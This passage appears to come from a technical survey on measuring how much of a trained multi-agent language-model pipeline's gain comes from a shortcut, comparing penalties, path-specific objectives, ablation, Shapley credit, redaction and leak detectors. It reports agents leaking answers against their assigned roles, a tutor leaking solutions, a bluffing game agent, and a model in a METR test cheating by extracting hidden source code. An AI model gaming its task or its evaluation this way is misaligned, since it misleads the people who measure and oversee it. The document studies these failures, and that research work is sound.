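The figures of 21% and 60% measure different things. At a penalty of 0.5, the tutor leaks about as often as it did before training, so the 21% estimates how much of the gain needed the additional leaks. The 60% comes from a penalty of 1.5, at which the tutor leaks less than a fifth as often as it did before training. That penalty also removes help that the untrained tutor was already giving, which the calculation already subtracts as part of the 11.3 points. The share therefore depends on how far the evaluator chooses to suppress the shortcut.

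The tutors trained at 1.5 and under the hard rule leak almost equally often, at 5.4% and 5.3%, but their shares are 60% and 95%, so the leak rate alone does not determine the share. One likely reason is that when the judges reject all eight practice conversations about a problem, the hard rule gives each of them −1. Training compares each conversation with the others in its group, so the tutor learns nothing from eight equal rewards. Under the ordinary rule, it can still learn which of the eight helped the student most. Letting the tutor plan privately before each reply lowered the hard rule's share to 63%, with a slightly higher leak rate.

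The results do not change steadily with the penalty either. Raising the penalty from 1.0 to 1.25 lowered the leak rate and raised the student's improvement, which could be variation between training runs. The penalty also covers more than leaks, since one of the two judge prompts covers whether the tutor was helpful and used the right tone. The student was a language model that could reread the conversation while answering, so none of these shares measures how much a person would have learned.

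### Why the lost gain is not a path-specific effect

A path-specific effect compares a trained system with the same system after someone has switched off the chosen paths. Retraining produces a different system. Let S be the score of the pipeline trained without a penalty and B its score with leaks blocked at test time, and let S′ and B′ be the same two scores for the pipeline trained under the penalty. Then

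S − S′ = (S − B) + (B − B′) − (S′ − B′)

The term S − B is how much the unpenalised system gains from the leaks. B − B′ is the difference between the two systems apart from leaks, and S′ − B′ is how much the penalised system gains from the remaining leaks.

The invented pipeline has S = 68 and B = 44, with a gain of 32 questions. Suppose the penalty makes the decomposer write more useful sub-questions, so that S′ = 55 and B′ = 52. The loss is then 24 − 8 − 3 = 13 questions, or 41% of the gain. If the penalty instead makes the decomposer leave out useful detail, so that S′ = 40 and B′ = 38, the loss is 24 + 6 − 2 = 28 questions, or 88%. Removing names from the unpenalised system gives 75% in both cases, because the penalty doesn't change that system.

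The tutor study has some evidence of redirected effort. A separate scoring model, not used in training, rated how well each tutor's replies supported the student's own work. The untrained tutor scored −0.2, the tutor trained without a penalty scored −2.8, and the tutor trained with a penalty of 0.5 scored 2.7. Avoiding leaks probably improves this rating, but the penalised tutor leaked about as often as the untrained one, so leaks alone are unlikely to explain the rise from −0.2 to 2.7. The penalised tutor seems to have learned ways of teaching that the unpenalised one did not use. The 79% of the gain that survived is therefore partly new and should not be read as the legitimate part of the original gain.

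Cao and colleagues argue that Role Anchor's penalty steers learning away from the shortcut rather than suppressing learning in general. As evidence, they defined a "drift direction" as the unanchored model's average parameter update during the epochs when drift was fastest, and measured how far each run's updates pointed in that direction. The decomposer pipeline scored +0.50 without the anchor and −0.06 with it, and the retrieval pipeline scored +0.22 without it and +0.006 with it.

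This evidence is weaker than it looks. The average update from those epochs contains everything the model was learning at the time, so a run that avoids its direction may be avoiding legitimate skill as well as the shortcut. The positive figures are also partly an artefact, because updates tend to point towards an average that includes them. For example, three equally large updates at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.58 with their mean. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any unrelated run would be expected to give a figure near zero. A useful control would be to measure the updates of one unanchored seed against the drift direction of another.

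The similarity between successive updates is more informative. With the anchor, it fell from 0.32 to 0.20 in the retrieval pipeline, so that model probably kept learning something consistent. In the decomposer pipeline it fell from 0.36 to 0.07, which Cao and colleagues describe as close to random. They infer that little remained to be learned once leaking was ruled out. But similarity would also fall this way if the penalty prevented the decomposer from learning better sub-questions. Running the solver on redacted messages from both trained decomposers would help distinguish these explanations by supplying B and B′. Cao and colleagues do not report such a test.

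### Making the shortcut worthless

A penalty makes a leak reduce the reward, which is a bigger change than stopping the leak from raising it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) worked out the theory of the smaller change several years before Role Anchor. It starts from the instrumental control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines with a natural indirect effect. An agent has this incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher reward. A causal graph allows the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the agent's decision through the variable to the reward. In a decomposer trained on final answers, the path from message to planted name to score meets this condition.

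Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. Most of their examples concern people's preferences and beliefs, but they also mention systems with deliberately separated roles, such as judges who have to apply the law and ignore its political consequences. A path-specific objective rewards an action a as if the delicate state Z had taken the value it would have had under some default action ā:

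path-specific objective = U(a, Z(ā))

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, with "on the path" as its default value, pushing gains nothing because the objective evaluates the short path as if it were still blocked, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, so it still responds to the delicate state but doesn't try to change it.

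For the decomposer, Z would be the planted name, and the default could be no name. The trainer would redact every message before the solver reads it and reward the decomposer for the result. "Nepal" and "#1" would then get the same reward, and the pressure towards leaking, which is proportional to the gap between their success rates, would disappear. This comes closer than a penalty to showing what the system would have learned if the shortcut had not been rewarded. The choice of default matters here too, since using the names that the untrained decomposer would have planted would address only the leaks that training added.

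The result depends on how finely the graph divides the message. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games by cutting the whole path from one player's signal to the other player's decision. In a war game, a player who is weak 10% of the time can bluff by defending instead of retreating. Bluffing earns 2.9 on average and honesty earns 2.8. With the path cut, the player learned to be honest. In the other game, a player could earn something only by telling a partner which number to bet on, and with the path cut it learned nothing. A decomposer is like this second player because it can affect the score only through its message, so cutting the whole message would credit the entire gain to the shortcut.

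Sahbane and colleagues did better in the second game with a shield, which checks each candidate policy for deception during training and keeps the last safe policy if the candidate fails. The player then learned the best honest policy. The check covers every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with a handful of states but not for free text.

Removing an incentive may not stop the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a broader concept, the impact incentive, that includes such predictable side effects. A decomposer trained on redacted messages might likewise keep planting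 names at its old rate, since training would not penalise it for doing so. The evaluator would therefore have to redact the decomposer's messages at test time as well.

The problem is harder when the forbidden and permitted variables carry the same information. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe a game company whose algorithm matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player comes to overrate the mace, which is the manipulation the company wants to stop rewarding, and also learns how to use one, which is harmless. These changes always occur together, so the algorithm has no data on players who have learned about maces without overrating them. It may then use the knowledge as a proxy for the inflated opinion, predict a sale, and keep matching players as before. In reply, one of the researchers behind the incentive concept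 agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced.

Sub-questions have the same weakness. If training ignores the name "Nepal" but still rewards the wording around it, then "the country whose capital is Kathmandu" earns the reward the name used to earn. The retrained pipeline would keep much of its score, its insertion rate would not reveal the shortcut, and the evaluator would count the remaining gain as legitimate learning.

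## Removing components and dividing the credit

Retraining under a penalty needs at least one more training run, and the tutor study used seven. Ablation, which removes or replaces a component and records how the score changes, needs only more test runs. Developers use it mainly to decide which parts of a system to keep. Ablation divides a gain among components rather than causal paths, so even a complete breakdown may not show how much of the gain came from a shortcut.

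### Removing, adding and averaging

Leave-one-out ablation starts with the full system, removes one component and measures the drop in performance. Add-one-in ablation starts with a bare system, adds one component and measures the gain. Removing a component altogether can break a pipeline. For example, a solver without a decomposer receives no sub-questions. Replacing the component with its untrained version avoids this and isolates what training added to it.

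The effect of removing a component depends on which other components are in place. In the earlier four-way example, the pipeline scored 0.40 before training, 0.60 with only the new sender, 0.55 with only the new receiver and 0.65 with both. Removing the new sender therefore lowers the score by 0.10 if the new receiver is in place and by 0.20 if it is not.

| | Sender | Receiver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
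| Add one in | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Leave one out | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average of the two | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Only the last row adds up to the gain of 0.25. Where the two components overlap, add-one-in counts the same questions twice and leave-one-out doesn't count them at all.

The last row is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join:

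Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, |S| is the number of components in the set S, and v(S) is the score when the components in S are trained and the rest are untrained. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With two components there are two orders, so the sender's value is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15.

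Shapley values always add up to the total gain, because every order of adding components starts with the untrained system and ends with the fully trained one. But weighting the orders equally is a convention, and it splits the credit for the overlapping questions equally between the components without showing which one was responsible.

Ablation needs no cross-world assumption, because every v(S) is the score of a system that someone can build and run. Leave-one-out needs only one extra system per component, while Shapley values need every combination of components, or 32 systems for five components and 1,024 for ten.

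### Five components in 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt, added without any training. The study scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one. With Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent scored 0.047 with none of the components and 0.210 with all five, a difference of 0.163.

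Liu reports the Shapley values, and the other two columns follow from the 32 scores. A positive number means that the component helped.

| Component | Added to the bare agent | Removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
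| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Sum | 0.283 | 0.204 | 0.164 |

The Shapley values sum to the true difference, apart from rounding, while the other two columns overshoot it by 74% and 25%. Memory improves the bare agent's score but lowers the full agent's. Structured reasoning is odder because its average effect is lower than the effect measured by either of its single ablations. Adding it to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

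Liu also describes tool use as capturing 70% of the total value, but that percentage counts negative values as positive. Relative to the actual difference of 0.163, tool use accounts for 109% and the other four components together account for −9%. Liu notes that part of the tool-use credit is an artefact, because the same block of instructions contains the command for submitting an answer. An agent without that block may know the answer but have no proper way to submit it, much like the solo agents in TeamBench that never wrote the sign-off file.

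Tool use alone beat the full agent, and Liu calls this kind of loss cross-component interference. The result held over ten random seeds, with averages of 0.233 for tool use alone and 0.177 for the full agent (p = 0.023). The effects of adding single components are less stable. Adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 0.104 in the single sweep behind the table, but by 0.006 over ten seeds. For planning, the drop shrank from 0.080 to 0.011, though planning still lowered the score over ten seeds when structured reasoning was also present. The sign of planning's Shapley value therefore looks more reliable than its size.

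On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the full agent scored 0.24, while the best combination of components (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) scored 0.43. Both scores come from one run on 100 problems, and choosing the best of 32 combinations on those same problems biases the top score upward. Planning seems to cause most of the full agent's shortfall, since removing it alone raised the score to 0.42. Planning's Shapley value on GSM8K is only −0.057, but that figure averages its effect over many agents that nobody intends to build. A developer deciding whether to drop planning from this agent needs the 0.18 difference instead.

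Liu argues that adding components one at a time is unreliable, and gives GSM8K as a case where such a search stops at tool use alone, with a score of 0.22. The paper's results contradict this example. Adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, so the search would find the best combination.

The credit a component gets also depends on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by the same amount with the 70-billion-parameter one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the combinations Liu tested scored within a fraction of a point of one another, so components other than tool use earned little credit.

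### The choice of baseline

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CapaBench, a benchmark that replaces components instead of deleting them. Its agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, by default. The evaluator swaps in a stronger model for every combination of modules, which gives 16 agents. This is close to swapping trained components for untrained ones, and the same formula applies.

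With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, accuracy on maths problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The action module received credit for 44.2 points of the gain, reasoning for 13.1, reflection for 4.2 and planning for 3.8. On operating-system tasks, reasoning received credit for 45.8 points of the 59.8-point gain and action for 7.1.

A low value here means that the stronger model did the module's job little better than Llama did, not that the module is useless. To see how much the baseline matters, Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo as the default model and checked how often two stronger models kept their relative rank. The order held in 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Random rankings would agree half the time, so the reflection values apparently give very little information about which model reflects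 best. The average of the four percentages is 77%, not the 85% in the paper.

Yang and colleagues also used the values to assemble agents from different models' modules. The assembled agent beat the best single model in four of seven task areas, tied in two, and lost in maths, 83.8% to 86.6%. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that combining high-value modules consistently improves performance. A module's value is measured in combination with particular modules and may not hold with others.

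### When the pieces do not add up

Research on the efficiency of AI training has run into the same problem on a larger scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that factor to particular inventions by removing them from a small model (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

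Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but making all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for three kinds of improvement that the experiments left out brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Much of the rest may come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older network. The transformer's advantage was a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360, of which the move to transformers supplies 352. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. In one sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two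 trends by a quarter moved the total as low as 485 and as high as 35,860.

The small ablations were accurate for small models, but applying their figures to large ones would be a mistake. Evaluators run the same risk when they ablate a copy of a pipeline that is cheaper to run, though the error may go in the other direction. If the copy has a weaker solver, the ablation would overstate the contribution of a leaking decomposer, because leaks help weak solvers most.

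Components can also interact inside a single model. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of components in the language model GPT2-small and often found that the combined effect was larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

### One model trained alone

Some ablations remove the joint training and leave the workflow intact. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* includes a control in which a single model trains alone on the same task and then takes every role in the workflow. If the control scores as well as the jointly trained workflow, joint training added nothing beyond what training a single model on the task provides.

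These are the accuracies on maths problems for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with separate trainable parameters for each role:

| Workflow | Untrained | Roles trained together | Model trained alone, placed in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1% | 55.5% | 58.5% |

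The voting workflow gained 19.7 points with joint training, but the control gained almost as much. Only the generator and evaluator clearly benefited from training together.

The paper then divides the credit for that workflow's lead over a single answer from the model trained alone. It adds the parts in a fixed order, starting with a rule that retries any attempt cut off by the length limit. It then adds the jointly trained generator and finally replaces the rule with the evaluator. The rows are in percentage points, with small rounding differences.

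| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying cut-off attempts | 1.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Generator | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Evaluator | 5.2 | −2.8 | 0.3 |
| Total lead | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

At the two larger sizes, most of the lead comes from the retries, which a developer could add in a few lines of code. The 4-billion-parameter model trained alone did about as well as the workflow when its length limit was tripled, scoring 76.3% in one response against the workflow's 75.2%.

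At the smallest size, the evaluator receives most of the credit, 5.2 points, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of good criticism from the effect of leaked answers. In a separate test of the same trained models, the workflow turned a wrong first attempt into a right final answer on 408 of 1,412 problems. In 344 of those 408 cases, the correct answer appeared in the evaluator's output before it appeared in the generator's. The corresponding figures were 88 of 293 at 1.7 billion parameters and 34 of 503 at 4 billion, so leaks became rarer as the generator became stronger.

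Two more runs better isolate the effect of the evaluator's text. In both, the fixed rule decided on retries. The smallest workflow scored 37.4% when the generator saw the text and 34.3% when it didn't, compared with 39.5% for the normal version. The text therefore added about 3 points, including the effect of any legitimate criticism in it, even though it gave away the answer on 24% of all problems. The generator could apparently have solved most of those problems on a retry without being told the answer. Whether giving away answers violated the evaluator's role depends on what the designer intended.

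### Repairs and harms

An evaluator can also grade the answer at every stage and record where it changed. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this for pipelines in which a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with the proposal in view, and a critic reviews the result. A stage repairs an answer if it changes it from wrong to right, and harms it if it changes it from right to wrong. When the final answer is wrong, Barrak blames whichever of the executor or critic harmed it, or the planner if neither did.

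Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions, the planner's answer was wrong in 40.5% of cases with GPT-4o, 13.4% with Claude and 7.4% with Gemini. As executors, they had these rates:

| Executor | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% |

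The paper presents these rates as totals over all three of its benchmarks, but each one corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 789 or 526, the case counts for AGIEval alone. The denominators also include the many questions the planner had already answered correctly, which left the executor nothing to repair. If each planner made about the same number of errors in every arrangement, Claude repaired roughly half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about one in seven, and GPT-4o about one in twelve.

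Even these adjusted rates don't compare the executors fairly. Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, whose mistakes were probably the easiest to fix, while Gemini followed only Claude or itself. A fair comparison would give every executor the same set of wrong proposals.

Grading each stage shows where errors enter a pipeline, which a final score cannot do, but it can mislead when used to detect shortcuts. Barrak's planner is supposed to propose an answer, so a correct proposal is good work. A decomposer that must leave the answer to the solver breaks its role if it plants the correct answer in a sub-question, yet the same grading method would record no error at that stage. If the decomposer instead kept to its role and wrote an abstract sub-question containing no answer, a grader that looks for one would record a failure that the solver then repaired.

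### Why component credit cannot reveal a shortcut

Every ablation figure is calculated from the scores v(S), which contain no information about the messages. Two pipelines can have the same scores for every combination of trained and untrained components even if the decomposer in one learned to write "the population of #1" more clearly and the decomposer in the other learned to write "Nepal". Leave-one-out, add-one-in and the Shapley value would then be identical for both pipelines. More test questions or components would not help, because the scores would still not show what the components did.

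Dividing the credit can even lead a developer to train the wrong component. Suppose an untrained pipeline gets 40 of 100 questions right. Training only the solver raises this to 60, training only the decomposer raises it to 75 because the decomposer leaks answers, and training both raises it to 78. The solver's Shapley value is 11.5 questions and the decomposer's is 26.5. By leave-one-out, the solver's training is worth only 3 questions. A developer who relied on these numbers might stop training the solver and put more effort into the decomposer, even though the solver had learned its intended task and the decomposer had stopped doing the task it was meant for.

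The formula would work for paths if the evaluator could switch each path on and off separately. In the earlier example with planted names, the names accounted for 58% to 63% of the gain when the evaluator removed them from the trained system, and for 91% to 105% when they were added to the old wording. Treating the wording and the names as two components and averaging over both orders gives the names 77% to 81% of the gain. To get that figure, the evaluator must already have separated the names from the wording and decided that the names were forbidden.

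## One simulated pipeline measured by each method

The shortcut shares in the earlier sections come from different systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to the method. To compare the methods, this section applies each one to the same invented pipeline, whose rates are known. The pipeline is loosely based on Cao and colleagues' decomposer and solver, and only the decomposer changes during training.

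Each message either leaks the answer or doesn't, and its sub-questions are either good or bad. The solver is right 90% of the time if the message leaks the answer. Otherwise it is right 60% of the time with good sub-questions and 20% with bad ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with good sub-questions | 25% | 50% |
| Messages that leak | 10% | 60% |
| Accuracy if nothing leaked | 0.30 | 0.40 |
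| Accuracy as scored | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The two features are independent, so good sub-questions are as likely to come with a leak as bad ones. With g for the fraction of messages that have good sub-questions and ℓ for the fraction that leak,

accuracy = 0.9 × ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × (0.2 + 0.4 × g)

The gain is 0.34. All figures are exact averages, as if the test had unlimited questions.

### The share under each method

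| Method | Comparison | Shortcut share |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate changed last | 0.45 to 0.70 | 74% |
| Leak rate changed first | 0.36 to 0.66 | 88% |
| Shapley average of the two orders | – | 81% |
| Leaks redacted before and after training | Gain falls from 0.34 to 0.10 | 71% |
| Leaks redacted in the trained system only | 0.70 to 0.40 | 88% |
| Retrained with leaks held at 10%, good sub-questions reach 70% | 0.70 to 0.522 | 52% |
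| Retrained with leaks held at 10%, good sub-questions reach 35% | 0.70 to 0.396 | 89% |

The methods describe the pipeline's behavior in the same way, and most of the differences in their results arise because they measure the contribution of the better sub-questions at different leak rates. A leak makes the quality of the sub-questions irrelevant, so the improvement in sub-questions contributes 0.10 × (1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leak rate. This is 0.10 if nothing leaks, 0.09 at the old leak rate and 0.04 at the new one. Subtracting each of these from the gain and dividing by 0.34 gives 71%, 74% and 88%. The Shapley value is the average of the last two percentages.

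*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) also uses Shapley values to divide a change among causal mechanisms. The 81% that this method gives for the simulated pipeline isn't the loss from any single change a developer could make to it.

Medical researchers have separate names for two of the figures. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* examines whether earlier drug use leads to treatment failure by way of drug resistance. It defines the proportion mediated as the indirect effect divided by the total effect, and the proportion eliminated as

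(total effect − controlled direct effect with no resistance) ÷ total effect

With leaks in place of resistance, the proportion mediated is 74% and the proportion eliminated is 71%. The two are close only because the old decomposer rarely leaked. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns that blocking an intermediate variable need not prevent half of an effect, even if half of the effect passes through that variable. Here the pure indirect effect is 88% of the gain, but blocking leaks in both versions removes 71%.

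Redacting only the trained system also gives 88%, but the match is a coincidence. The extra 0.06 compared with redacting both versions is the value of the old decomposer's own leaks.

The two retraining results differ because the decomposer learns to write good sub-questions at different rates under the penalty. If the rate stays at 25%, the share is 100%. If it reaches 50%, as it did without the penalty, the share is 74%, the same as when the leak rate is changed last. If it reaches 100%, the share is 21%. Retraining can therefore give a share anywhere from 21% to 100% for the same original system.

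Replacing the new decomposer with the old one lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.36, so component ablation attributes 100% of the gain to the decomposer. It would attribute the same share if the decomposer had never leaked.

### A detector that misses leaks

The redaction figures depend on the evaluator finding every leak. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of them in both versions, and the missed leaks are as helpful as the others. Leaks then remain in 2% of messages before training and 12% after. The redacted scores become 0.312 and 0.460, which leaves a gain of 0.148. The share of the gain attributed to leaks falls from 71% to 56%.

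Missed leaks do more damage when the evaluator discards leaking runs, because they make up a larger part of what is left. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, give a formula for test questions that leaked into training data. With no false alarms, it becomes

score of kept runs = [(1 − ℓ) × C + ℓ × m × L] ÷ [(1 − ℓ) + ℓ × m]

where C is the accuracy of clean runs, L the accuracy of leaking runs and m the fraction of leaks that the detector misses. After training, the kept runs score (0.16 + 0.108) ÷ 0.52 = 0.515 instead of 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.313 before training, so the shortcut share is 40%. With a perfect detector, discarding would have given 71%, like redaction.

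Chai and colleagues also tested filtering on a model they had deliberately trained on questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Their detector missed about 14% of the leaked questions at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. After filtering, the score was still substantially inflated as the fraction of leaked questions grew.

An evaluator can correct for a known error rate. A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of leaks it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of clean messages it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard correction for the measured rate:

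true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 12.5% of the old decomposer's messages and 50% of the new one's. The correction recovers the true rates of 10% and 60%. If there are no false alarms and missed leaks help as much as detected ones, dividing the redaction result of 56% by 0.8 recovers 71%.

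The correction fails if training changes how the decomposer leaks. Suppose the new decomposer often describes the answer indirectly, so the detector finds only 60% of its leaks but still finds 80% of the old decomposer's. Redaction then gives a share of 39%. The detector flags 38% of the new messages, and correcting with the old sensitivity gives a leak rate of 44%, well below the true rate of 60%.

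Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this problem when a judge model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

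A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on both models before sharing a correction between them. For a pipeline, this means labelling messages from both the old and the new decomposer by hand. Agreement between the two error rates still doesn't guarantee a good comparison. On maths questions, the rates were statistically compatible, but the shared correction produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

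### Leaks that concentrate on hard questions

Discarding has been harmless so far because leaks were unrelated to question difficulty. In a variant of the trained pipeline, half the questions are hard. Without a leak, the solver correctly answers 60% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. The decomposer leaks on 30% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. The overall leak rate is still 60%, and accuracy without leaks is still 40%.

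| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking runs | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy as scored | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy with leaking runs discarded | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy with leaks redacted | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Discarding gives 0.55 because seven of every eight remaining runs are on easy questions. If the leak rates for easy and hard questions were swapped, it would give 0.25. The accuracy within each group is correct in both cases, so an evaluator who can sort questions by difficulty could fix the problem by weighting each group by its original share of runs. That requires enough clean runs on hard questions, which here make up only 5% of all runs.

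Some evidence suggests that leaks matter more on hard tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded bugs that models had probably seen in training from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. For all ten leading submissions, the success rate fell by more than 20% in relative terms on bugs rated at one to four hours of work, but by less than 10% on bugs rated at under an hour. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. However, relative drops exaggerate this pattern, because losing 5 points is a 25% drop from a success rate of 20% but only about a 6% drop from 80%. The excluded bugs may also have differed in difficulty from those that remained.

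The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) had to choose between these treatments when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
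|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Discarding left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that evaluators may discard rule-breaking runs when they are rare and mark them as failures when they are common. This is sensible for a leaderboard, where the aim is to stop models gaining from cheating, but it works badly for a before-and-after comparison if an evaluator applies it to each version separately. In the original invented pipeline, discarding the old system's few leaks gives an accuracy of 0.30, and counting the new system's many leaks as wrong gives 0.16. Training would appear to lower accuracy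 by 0.14, although it raised accuracy without leaks by 0.10.

### Clumsy redaction, missing replays and small tests

Redaction can also harm the message. Suppose each edited message lowers the solver's chance of success by 10 percentage points compared with a naturally abstract one. The redacted scores become 0.29 and 0.34, and the share rises from 71% to 85%. Redacting both versions doesn't cancel the error, because the evaluator edits six times as many messages after training. The evaluator could detect the 10-point loss by applying a sham redaction to clean messages.

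The choice of method matters even more if nobody can rerun the pipeline. Suppose the evaluator has only the logs of both versions and knows that leaks are unrelated to question difficulty within each version. The evaluator can calculate the 71% from the clean runs, which score 0.30 and 0.40. Calculating the share with the leak rate changed last requires the score of the new decomposer with the old one's leaks, which the logs don't contain. Robins and colleagues give bounds for this missing score when both the mediator and the outcome are yes-or-no variables. Here the bounds are 0.30 and 0.50, which put the share between 59% and 118%. To get the 74%, the evaluator must also assume that the questions on which the old decomposer leaked were not unusual for the new system.

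The same limit applies in research on people. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that experiments can test controlled direct effects but not natural ones. Robins and colleagues describe a test of controlled direct effects that assigns both the treatment and the mediator at random. The pipeline equivalent would run the old and new versions with and without leaks and compare the results with the averages in the logs. If the results and the averages differed, something such as difficulty would be affecting both the leaks and the answers.

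Finally, the exact averages leave out sampling error. With 200 test questions, as in Cao and colleagues' decomposer test, the redacted gain of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.047 if the runs are independent. Even if the evaluator knew the total gain exactly, the 95% interval for the 71% would run from 43% to 98%. That interval is wider than the gap between the redaction and reordering estimates, 71% and 88%. With 2,000 questions, it would run from 62% to 79%. Running both versions on the same questions can narrow the interval further, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

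### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumption | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing leaks first or last | What does the new leaking habit add to the old system, or to the new one? | The evaluator can recombine names and wording without spoiling the message | Reassemble unchanged messages and see whether the score holds | Two mixed scores |
| Shapley average | How much credit does each feature get if all orders count equally? | As above, and an equal weighting of orders suits the purpose | Publish the result for every order | Every combination of features |
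| Redacting both versions | How much of the gain would disappear if neither version could leak? | The detector finds the leaks, and editing does no other harm | Hand-label messages from both versions, and run a sham redaction | Solver reruns on flagged messages |
| Redacting the trained version | What would the current system lose without leaks? | As above | As above | Fewer solver reruns |
| Discarding leaking runs | How accurate are the runs without leaks? | Clean runs are typical of the whole test | Redact and rerun a sample of the discarded runs | No reruns |
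| Retraining under a penalty | How much less would the system gain if training discouraged leaks? | The penalty affects only leaks, and training finds a good alternative | Use several seeds, and compare redacted scores of both trained systems | New training runs |
| Swapping a component | How much did training that component contribute? | The old component works with the others | Test the swap in more than one combination | One extra score per component |

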